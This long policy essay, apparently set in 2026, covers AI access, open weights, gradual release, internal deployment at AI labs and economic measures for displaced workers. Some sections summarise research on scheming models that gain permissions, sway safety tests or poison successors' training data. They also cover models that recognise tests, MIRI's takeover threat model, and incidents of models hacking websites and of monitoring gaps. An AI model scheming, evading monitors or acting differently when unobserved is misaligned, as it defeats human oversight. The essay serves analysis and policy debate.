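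A right usually means that somebody has a duty to provide something, and Lehane does not say who would have to provide AI to people who lack it. He is more specific about what governments could do for the industry, such as opening public data and speeding up approval of power plants and data centres. All of this would benefit OpenAI, as well as others. The company describes the list as a starting point. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, credited the company with putting the ideas on paper but said most of them were not new, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

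#### Universal basic compute

In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested a form of access more like property. Instead of a universal basic income, everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) again raised a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, as one of several strange-sounding ideas that OpenAI was open to.

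Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. If that company shared all of them equally among 8 billion people, each person would get about 18 minutes of one chip's time per day. At $2 an hour, that is worth 60 cents per person per day, or about $1.75 trillion a year in total. The company would have no chips left for its own research or paying customers.

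Sixty cents matters to someone who lives on two or three dollars a day, and that person would probably sell their share of compute. The buyers would mostly be organisations that already use a lot of AI. Universal basic compute would therefore work better as income than as a way to spread power. Banning sales would change this, but many of the poorest people would then get little from their shares.

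The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that on 30 April 2026 Altman said he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as before. According to Weeks, a newsletter writer, he now favoured collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks objects that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxes. A public wealth fund, which OpenAI also proposed in April 2026, would be a form of collective ownership in equities.

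#### Digital public goods

A digital public good is open software, data, standards or content that meets certain safeguards and supports the United Nations' development goals. The international alliance that certifies these goods had not recognised any AI system under its standard when the United Nations University published the study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

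One difficulty is deciding what has to be open. An ordinary program is mostly source code, but an AI system also depends on its weights and training data. Requiring a developer to publish everything could expose private data or make misuse easier, which would conflict with the standard's rule against doing harm.

A free licence may also be of little use. A health ministry can download a model at no cost and still lack the chips to run it, the engineers to maintain it and the medical data in its patients' languages. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend shared computing power for public-interest projects, training data in local languages, and the local expertise to test and audit models. They would also tie continued funding to regular reports on results, so that a project could not rely on its original certificate alone. These measures cost much more than publishing a model, but they address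 the reasons people cannot use it.

#### Sharing benefits between countries

GovAI outlines options for leading countries to share three things: the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; and some of the profits or tax revenue. Sharing resources gives the recipient the most independence but also raises the most serious security concerns. Access to finished systems is easier to provide but also easier to cut off. A share of the money lets a country set its own priorities, though it may still have to buy its AI abroad.

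Dennis and colleagues point out that leading countries could offer benefits in return for compliance with safety rules. Poorer countries would then have a reason to help keep dangerous systems away from criminals. But a powerful country could use the same arrangement to extract unrelated concessions, so it matters who sets the conditions and who can suspend the benefits. Dennis and colleagues would start immediately with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, and negotiate more ambitious ones in a forum that includes the recipients.

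#### Joint development by middle powers

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth and expertise that cannot on their own match the United States or China. Several could pool their money, chips and researchers to build a model they own. They would not need a leading country's permission to use it, although they would probably still need foreign chips.

Davidson and colleagues support frontier development in several countries because it makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. According to figures they cite from the research group Epoch AI, the cost of a leading model rises 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds. At that rate, a coalition that could afford a tenth of the computing power used in today's largest training run could match the resulting model in about two years. The coalition would then have a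 dependable model for its hospitals and public services, although the leaders would have better ones by that time.

Its members would also have to agree on who may use the model and whether to publish the weights. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement as a precedent for sharing such decisions. Under that agreement, the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons. A new competitor might also push other developers to take more risks, a danger that Dennis and colleagues note for benefit sharing in general.

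### Whether weaker models are enough

OpenAI's April 2026 paper contains an important qualification to the case for wide access. The company expects that some systems may need controls for safety, and adds that taking part in an economy shaped by AI "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". It says people should instead have AI that is useful, affordable and private and that gives them real influence. Gardels reproduces the passage in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Lehane had made the same reservation in August 2025.

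In June, Altman and Pachocki set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and said they wanted many people, companies and countries to hold power. These two aims are compatible only if a personal AGI can be much weaker than the best existing system.

A weaker model is enough for many purposes. A person who wants to understand a medical bill needs a correct explanation, and the explanation is no worse because someone else has a stronger model. In a lawsuit, a market or an election campaign, people also need to keep up with their opponents. Frazier's tenant might argue much better with a free model than without one and still lose to a landlord who has a better one. Access to weaker models therefore resolves much of the fairness concern, but not the part about competition between people.

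Delayed public access answers the argument about concentrated power only if the public's models are not far behind. So far, a delay of a few months has left the public with models recognisably similar to the best. That could change if AI automates its own development. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. A four-month lead would then be like the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's estimate of something that has never happened, but even a much smaller gap would make the public's models a poor check on the leader's.

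Access can be spread without giving everyone the strongest model. Davidson and colleagues want auditors, legislators from every major party and foreign governments to have access to capabilities that are too dangerous to release publicly. For this access to serve as a check, the holders' independence from one another matters most. Five institutions with guaranteed access, answering to different people, would probably be a better check than several hundred customers whom one company can cut off.

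OpenAI proposes other protections against concentrated power, including audits of the most dangerous models, limits on government use of AI, and company governance that takes account of the public interest. These could work even if most people have weaker models. But somebody has to enforce them, and an auditor checking a much stronger system for hidden loyalties may need a comparable system to find them.

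### The dispute over open weights

People can use a hosted model only as long as the host allows it. Those who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it whatever the developer or its government later decides, and they can adapt it without permission. Open weights appeal to people who worry about concentrated power for this reason, but the main objection to them is also that neither the developer nor the government can control how the model is used.

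*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) sets out the case against unrestricted release. Users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), which takes little money or effort. They can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model for something harmless, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its open models for military purposes.

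Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned that a developer might discover only after publishing a model that it had crossed a dangerous threshold. The evidence for the benefits was indirect and came mostly from older open-source software, which, by one study's projection, will contribute about 2.2 percent of GDP in the long run.

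Defenders of open weights ask what the danger is being compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other technology. An analyst first names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already was and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, and asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

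Many warnings are open to this reply, because showing that a chatbot can describe a dangerous pathogen proves little if a library has the same information. OpenAI ran a more useful comparison in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it added at most a little to what other open models could do.

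The same comparison is less reassuring for the models of 2026. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, which no search engine could have done. If a developer had published the weights of a model that could do this in April 2026, when only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, the marginal risk would have been substantial at least until defenders had fixed the flaws.

Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide how risk accumulates. If every release adds 5 percent to the existing risk, each increase might look acceptable, but after 20 releases the risk would be about 2.7 times what it was at the start. An evaluator can avoid this by also measuring against the risk at a fixed date, or against the level of harm that existing defences can handle.

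Tiered release is meant to keep the benefits of openness while applying different rules to different models. Some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, so applying the same rules to all ten would make little sense. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. Developers could release small models freely, but more capable ones would first have to pass tests, including attempts to strip out their safeguards.

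One developer can release a model that another considers too dangerous. When Özcan and colleagues were writing, companies and governments had no common standard for deciding which models were safe to open, and Meta had released its newest open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Tiers would need to bind developers in China as well as in Europe and the United States, or the most permissive developer would decide which models everyone can get.

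A tiered scheme would also usually keep the newest and most dangerous models closed, so it would not remove the gap that worries Davidson and colleagues. It would give people a model that no company could take away, and they would get better ones as developers released them. How much people could do with these models would depend on their computing power, which, as Goodman notes, the US Commerce Department described in 2024 as a significant chokepoint for innovation with open models. A clinic can run a small model on its own computer, but a university that wants to retrain a large one may have to rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

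## The case that gradual release leaves the main danger in place

Two research groups think the main danger comes from what developers build and how they use it themselves, whereas arguments about vetting, licensing and open weights mostly concern who may use a model once it is built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that developers are on course to build systems nobody can control, and that releasing the intermediate ones slowly doesn't change that. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, points out that a release schedule restricts only outsiders, while the developer's own staff may already be using a stronger model.

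### Endpoints, not pathways

MIRI is mainly worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does not forecast when ASI will arrive. AI might become truly dangerous within six months if existing systems turn out to be decent AI researchers when they think for long enough, or the field might stall for six years and then need another six to develop the missing idea.

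The prediction is about "endpoints, not pathways". On either path, AI keeps improving and humans cannot keep up indefinitely, so AIs gain power until some group of them could take the planet's resources. After that, people would do well only if those AIs cared about them.

The argument assumes that developers will keep improving AI until it can overpower humanity, and that they will not know by then how to give it goals that are safe for people. It also assumes that a system with unsafe goals will act on them once it can, and that people will be unable to correct it afterwards. Going slowly mainly affects the second assumption, because extra time could allow progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

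*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives MIRI's reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. Training automatically sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Developers still fail at much easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. Scher and colleagues do not fully defend the claim that alignment will remain unsolved, but they think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify drastic action, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks.

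Lessons from weaker systems may also not apply to the first system that can get around its developer's controls. Suppose this takes a capability of 100 on some scale. A step from 90 to 95 may cause trouble, but the developer can switch the model off and learn from what happened. A step from 98 to 101 is smaller, but a serious mistake there may leave nobody able to try again.

A weaker model might even behave well only because bad behaviour would fail. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar point that misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, such as when the model is confident nobody is testing it or has a lot to gain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Others therefore share MIRI's doubt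 that the next system will resemble the last.

### Whether people would use the warnings and the time

Supporters of gradual release reply that problems would appear first in weaker systems, while developers could still respond. Developers did respond to warnings in 2026. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents.

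But a warning helps only if somebody notices it. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reported another failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use left about 50,000 outside contractors without the filter that blocks dangerous biological information. It also switched off logging, so routine monitoring missed the problem through some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later found no evidence of misuse. It caught both failures while they were still fixable, which supports releasing models in small steps, but nearly a year is a long delay when models improve this quickly.

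Time has the same limitation, because it reduces the danger only if people use it to solve alignment or prepare a way to stop. AI may help with this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing.

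The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can safely rely on AI help with alignment research. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems, and stronger ones carry more of the risk that the research is meant to remove. The experiment suggests that AI can speed up alignment work that researchers know how to score, but nobody can score a method for controlling superintelligence by trying it and seeing whether it fails.

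### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

MIRI's alternative to gradual release is an international halt. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable but lets people keep using existing, safe applications. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

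The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. These limits are stricter than those in the July FRONTIER Act, which start at 10²⁶. They would have banned the run of about 5 × 10²⁴ operations that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, a model it gave away in 2025.

Governments would also track down AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. A small group with legal hardware could therefore secretly train a modest model but would struggle to train a banned one.

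Better algorithms would gradually undermine both these limits and the thresholds in the bills before Congress. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a run at the legal maximum could match what a 10²⁶ run achieves today after a little more than four years. The agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting the project.

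The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it could include several years of success in alignment research and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that some governments might abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They consider such abuse a smaller danger than letting one to ten people control a superintelligence.

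They also accepted that the political will did not exist in 2025, so they proposed beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The agreement would itself come in stages, but governments would know from the start that they were working towards a halt.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer to call a halt, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, because once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train next. That is a problem for the 2025 draft, because by late 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research. A halt agreed now would probably need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

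### Systems already at work inside the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect companies to have strong reasons to deploy their best systems this way. AI researchers are scarce and valuable, so a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. It may then prefer to release less, and might never release some systems at all.

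Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers, one of which is loss of control. A company might unknowingly assign AI research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. The system could gain computing power and permissions through its ordinary work, and if it also did safety research, it could influence the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic considers similar possibilities, such as a model that poisons the training data of later models.

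The other danger is that one company's leaders could accumulate power undetected. If AI improved AI quickly enough inside the company, they could acquire capabilities that no legislature, regulator or rival knew about. Davidson and colleagues had warned about exclusive access to powerful systems. Stix and colleagues add that outsiders might not know such systems exist, and so might not know to demand access.

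They recommend that companies combine several safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses:

- Test systems for scheming, and set up controls, before staff begin to use them.
- Decide which employees may use each system and for what, with stricter rules for the most capable ones.
- Create a technical team to monitor internal use and a board to supervise decisions about it.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a description of each system's capabilities and safeguards before internal use begins.
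- Agree on emergency plans with governments.

The obvious weakness is that companies would do most of this themselves. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for information, which would at least give companies a reason to co-operate.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, working with agents and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

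Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. 吕 reported that Anthropic thinks a system that could fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent. On a broader index of benchmarks, Model 2 led by about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to give it a wide range of skills. Model 2 shows that a company can rely on a model the public cannot use, but it does not show that Anthropic was hiding a huge lead.

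Anthropic soon had better models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) describes Model 4, which finished training in the autumn and scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, a public model. In December, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model was clearly ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

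### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best outside evidence on what AI does inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of estimates:

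| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that adds other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. But AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

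If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates roughly how much. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.

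Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is needed, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, about twelvefold, but this is weak confirmation because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

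### How delaying release can widen the gap

If a developer delays a release but keeps using and improving its models internally, the public falls further behind. If the developer's best model improves at a steady rate *r* and the public gets each model *d* months late, the difference in capability is *rd*. If *r* doubles, a six-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a one-year delay did before. An internal model can increase *r* by helping to build its successor.

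The public also falls behind in knowledge, because the acceleration in AI progress is clear only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Anthropic's August report shows how this can affect a safety decision. The company's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two. It told METR that its central estimate was just below two but that exceeding two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated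 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

A delay that also covers internal use does not widen the gap in this way. OpenAI's restrictions on internal work with Astra were a partial step towards such a delay, as was the 14-day internal wait Anthropic promised in November. But two weeks is short if the public waits for months or never gets the model.

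### Outside evaluators, disclosure and earlier rules

One remedy is to put outside evaluators inside the company. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders could not have got by testing public models, and it received no compensation from Anthropic except free use of its models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

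Such evaluators still depend on the company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, which is a valuable protection, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A regulator with a legal right to the full evidence would be in a stronger position, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena that evidence.

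Companies can also disclose internal use themselves. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but changed his mind because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Disclosure is less useful if it comes late or rests on weak evidence. The August report described the situation on 15 July, a month earlier, and Anthropic's staff were already relying on Model 2 when the public first heard of it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude to show much about risk.

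Legal duties could begin before a company uses a model internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that, in most, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some of them explicitly include internal use. Rules in other industries already limit who may handle dangerous pathogens and new chemicals inside an organisation. The SAFE AI Act's government tests would also come before internal use.

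Such a law would need to specify when a review is required, because a company that trains many exploratory models cannot put each one through a full review. It could require one when a model is materially more capable than the last one reviewed, or when the company first uses it to develop other models. Regulators would then need tests that can detect the increase in capability. Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in its models, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2.

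## Economic measures proposed alongside gradual release

Safety reviews assess whether a model is too dangerous to use, but not how many people it will put out of work. A model that passes every test may affect more jobs because more employers can use it. In April 2026, OpenAI published an economic plan to address these effects. Anthropic published its own in June, alongside its framework for dangerous models.

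Both companies think workers and governments need time to adjust. Anthropic (2026) wants to "buy time—month by month, and year by year". But extra time does little for people who can't support themselves while they adjust. A bookkeeper who loses her job at 50 may need a year to retrain, and she still has to pay rent. Meanwhile, the government loses the tax on her wages just as she starts to claim benefits.

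Access to AI does not replace a laid-off bookkeeper's wages. A free model might help her apply for jobs or learn a new trade, but her old employer can use the same model to do the books. A Right to AI would give her no income, and universal basic compute would give her only the 60 cents a day calculated above.

Employment can fall suddenly even when each model improves only slightly on the last. An employer may ignore five modest improvements and then close a department when the sixth makes the software good enough. Anthropic therefore treats the speed of adoption as a separate problem. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers. These would have to apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

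That is late to start, because in a labour force of 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent puts another 8.5 million people out of work. But a government that slowed adoption much earlier would hold back useful technology to prevent job losses that might never happen.

### The two plans compared

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces a 13-page document with 20 ideas for a transition to superintelligence, 11 of them mainly economic. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework instead addresses the spread of AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year. It groups its measures by how high unemployment rises: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, or above any historical peak.

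| Measure | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When support expands | When indicators cross set limits, with no figures given | At about 10 percent unemployment, and again above the historical peak |
| Support for people without work | Flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash payments, training vouchers | Longer unemployment insurance, then monthly payments for basic needs |
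| Wage insurance | Part of the automatic package | Available now, with a cap and a time limit; more generous in the worst case |
| Keeping workers | Incentives for firms that retain and retrain staff; trials of a four-day week | Tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| Benefits tied to a job | Portable between jobs | No direct counterpart |
| Taxes | Shift towards capital, AI profits and automated labour | New taxes only in the worst case, and only as candidates |
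| Ownership | A public wealth fund | Personal investment accounts now; perhaps a wealth fund later |
| Pace of adoption | A formal say for workers in how employers use AI | Government rules at about 10 percent unemployment |

Anthropic is clearer about when to act and cites evidence against some of its own proposals. OpenAI is bolder about tax, as it would start to shift the tax base without waiting for record unemployment. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for record unemployment.

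### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The United States has not had the mass unemployment that these plans prepare for. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

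The 19 percent figure is the gap between exposed jobs and the others, not the share of jobs that disappeared. The gap would be the same size if exposed jobs fell by 11 percent while the others grew by 10 percent, or if exposed jobs stayed level while the others grew by 23 percent.

The gap also does not prove that AI is responsible. Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026) notes that the Stanford team treats the pattern as descriptive. But an earlier version of the study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), gives some reason to suspect AI. They found that the changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than just assisting with it. The results also held when they left out technology firms, so a slump in that industry is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

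Other researchers looked for the effect in unemployment and did not find it. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when most of them enter the job market. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase.

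The payroll and survey results can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation, but she is not unemployed. A household survey may also be too small to detect a modest effect in one age group.

A third study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used it most, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, and the lowest-paid quarter of workers did worse than that, but employment did not detectably change. The Stanford team had found nearly the opposite in 2025, with employers adjusting through jobs and hardly at all through pay. The studies cover different groups and periods, but for now a government can't be sure whether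 it mainly needs to insure people against losing their jobs or against earning less in them.

Labour's share of income, the part workers receive as pay and benefits, is at a record low. It was 52.8 percent for business outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

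The labor share equals hourly pay divided by the value of what workers produce per hour. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it was 53.7 percent in the first quarter. A drop to 52.8 percent means that hourly pay fell about 1.7 percent behind hourly output in three months. This could happen because employers kept the gains from AI, or because profit margins rose for another reason.

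Most of the long decline also came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, too early for AI to have caused it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that the labor share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Phillips's figures put it mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 on. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but nobody has shown how much.

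### Support that switches on automatically

Because the evidence is so uncertain, it makes sense to write the rules for support now and use later data to determine when they apply. Under OpenAI's proposal, extra help would start when measures of displacement crossed set limits and end when the labour market recovered. Quartz points out that Congress would not have to pass a new law each time.

The United States already has a similar programme, Extended Benefits, which has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment since 1970. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions, and suggests a trigger that is automatic and the same in every state.

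Neither company has published a complete rule. One might look like this, with figures that are purely illustrative:

- **Indicator:** the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months.
- **Threshold:** 7 percent.
- **Payment:** $400 a week for up to 26 more weeks, for people whose ordinary benefits have run out.
- **Switching off:** no new claims once the average has stayed below 6 percent for six months.

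Suppose unemployment is 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4 percent in three successive months. The average is just over 6.8 percent, so payments don't start. If the next month's rate is 7.6 percent, the three-month average rises to 7.3 percent and payments begin. With 4 million people eligible, they cost $1.6 billion a week, or about $42 billion over the full 26 weeks. The lower limit for switching off matters because, with a single limit of 7 percent, a rate moving between 6.9 and 7.1 percent could start and stop the scheme every few months.

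The rule fails if people stop looking for work. In a labour force of 170 million with 8.5 million unemployed, the unemployment rate is 5 percent. If AI then eliminates 3 million jobs and the people who held them eventually stop searching, official statistics no longer count them in the labour force. The rate used as the trigger settles at 8.5 million out of 167 million, or 5.1 percent, even though 3 million people have lost their incomes.

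It would also miss the losses that researchers have reported so far. A worker whose pay stagnates is still employed. And if unemployment rose by ten percentage points among 10 million young workers, the national rate would rise by only about 0.6 points.

Anthropic uses unemployment as its main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly, but it would also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income. Adding indicators helps only if each has a sensible threshold. A rule that paid out whenever labour's share fell below 58 percent would have done so almost continuously since 2010, in good years and bad. The employment rate among people of working age would be a better indicator to use alongside unemployment, because it would reflect the 3 million people in the example.

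A government could instead pay only workers who lose their jobs because of AI. The United States took a similar approach to trade in 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance. Applicants had to show that something like imports or offshoring had contributed to their job loss, as OnLabor explains. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's idea of extra help for "industry-specific displacement" could repeat this, and prefers programmes open to all unemployed workers.

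Searchlight has the better argument here. A call-centre worker may lose her job because her employer lost a client whose customers now ask a chatbot instead. She could hardly prove this, and she has the same rent to pay whatever the cause. A scheme open to everyone would cost more in ordinary recessions, but people need help then too.

Any trigger for payments also depends on offices that can send the money. During the pandemic, many state unemployment systems took months to carry out emergency benefit extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic proposes modernising these systems now, which is probably the least controversial idea in either plan.

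### Wage insurance, portable benefits and shorter hours

Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If a worker moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay her $7,500 a year for a limited time. She could then accept the new job sooner without losing as much income.

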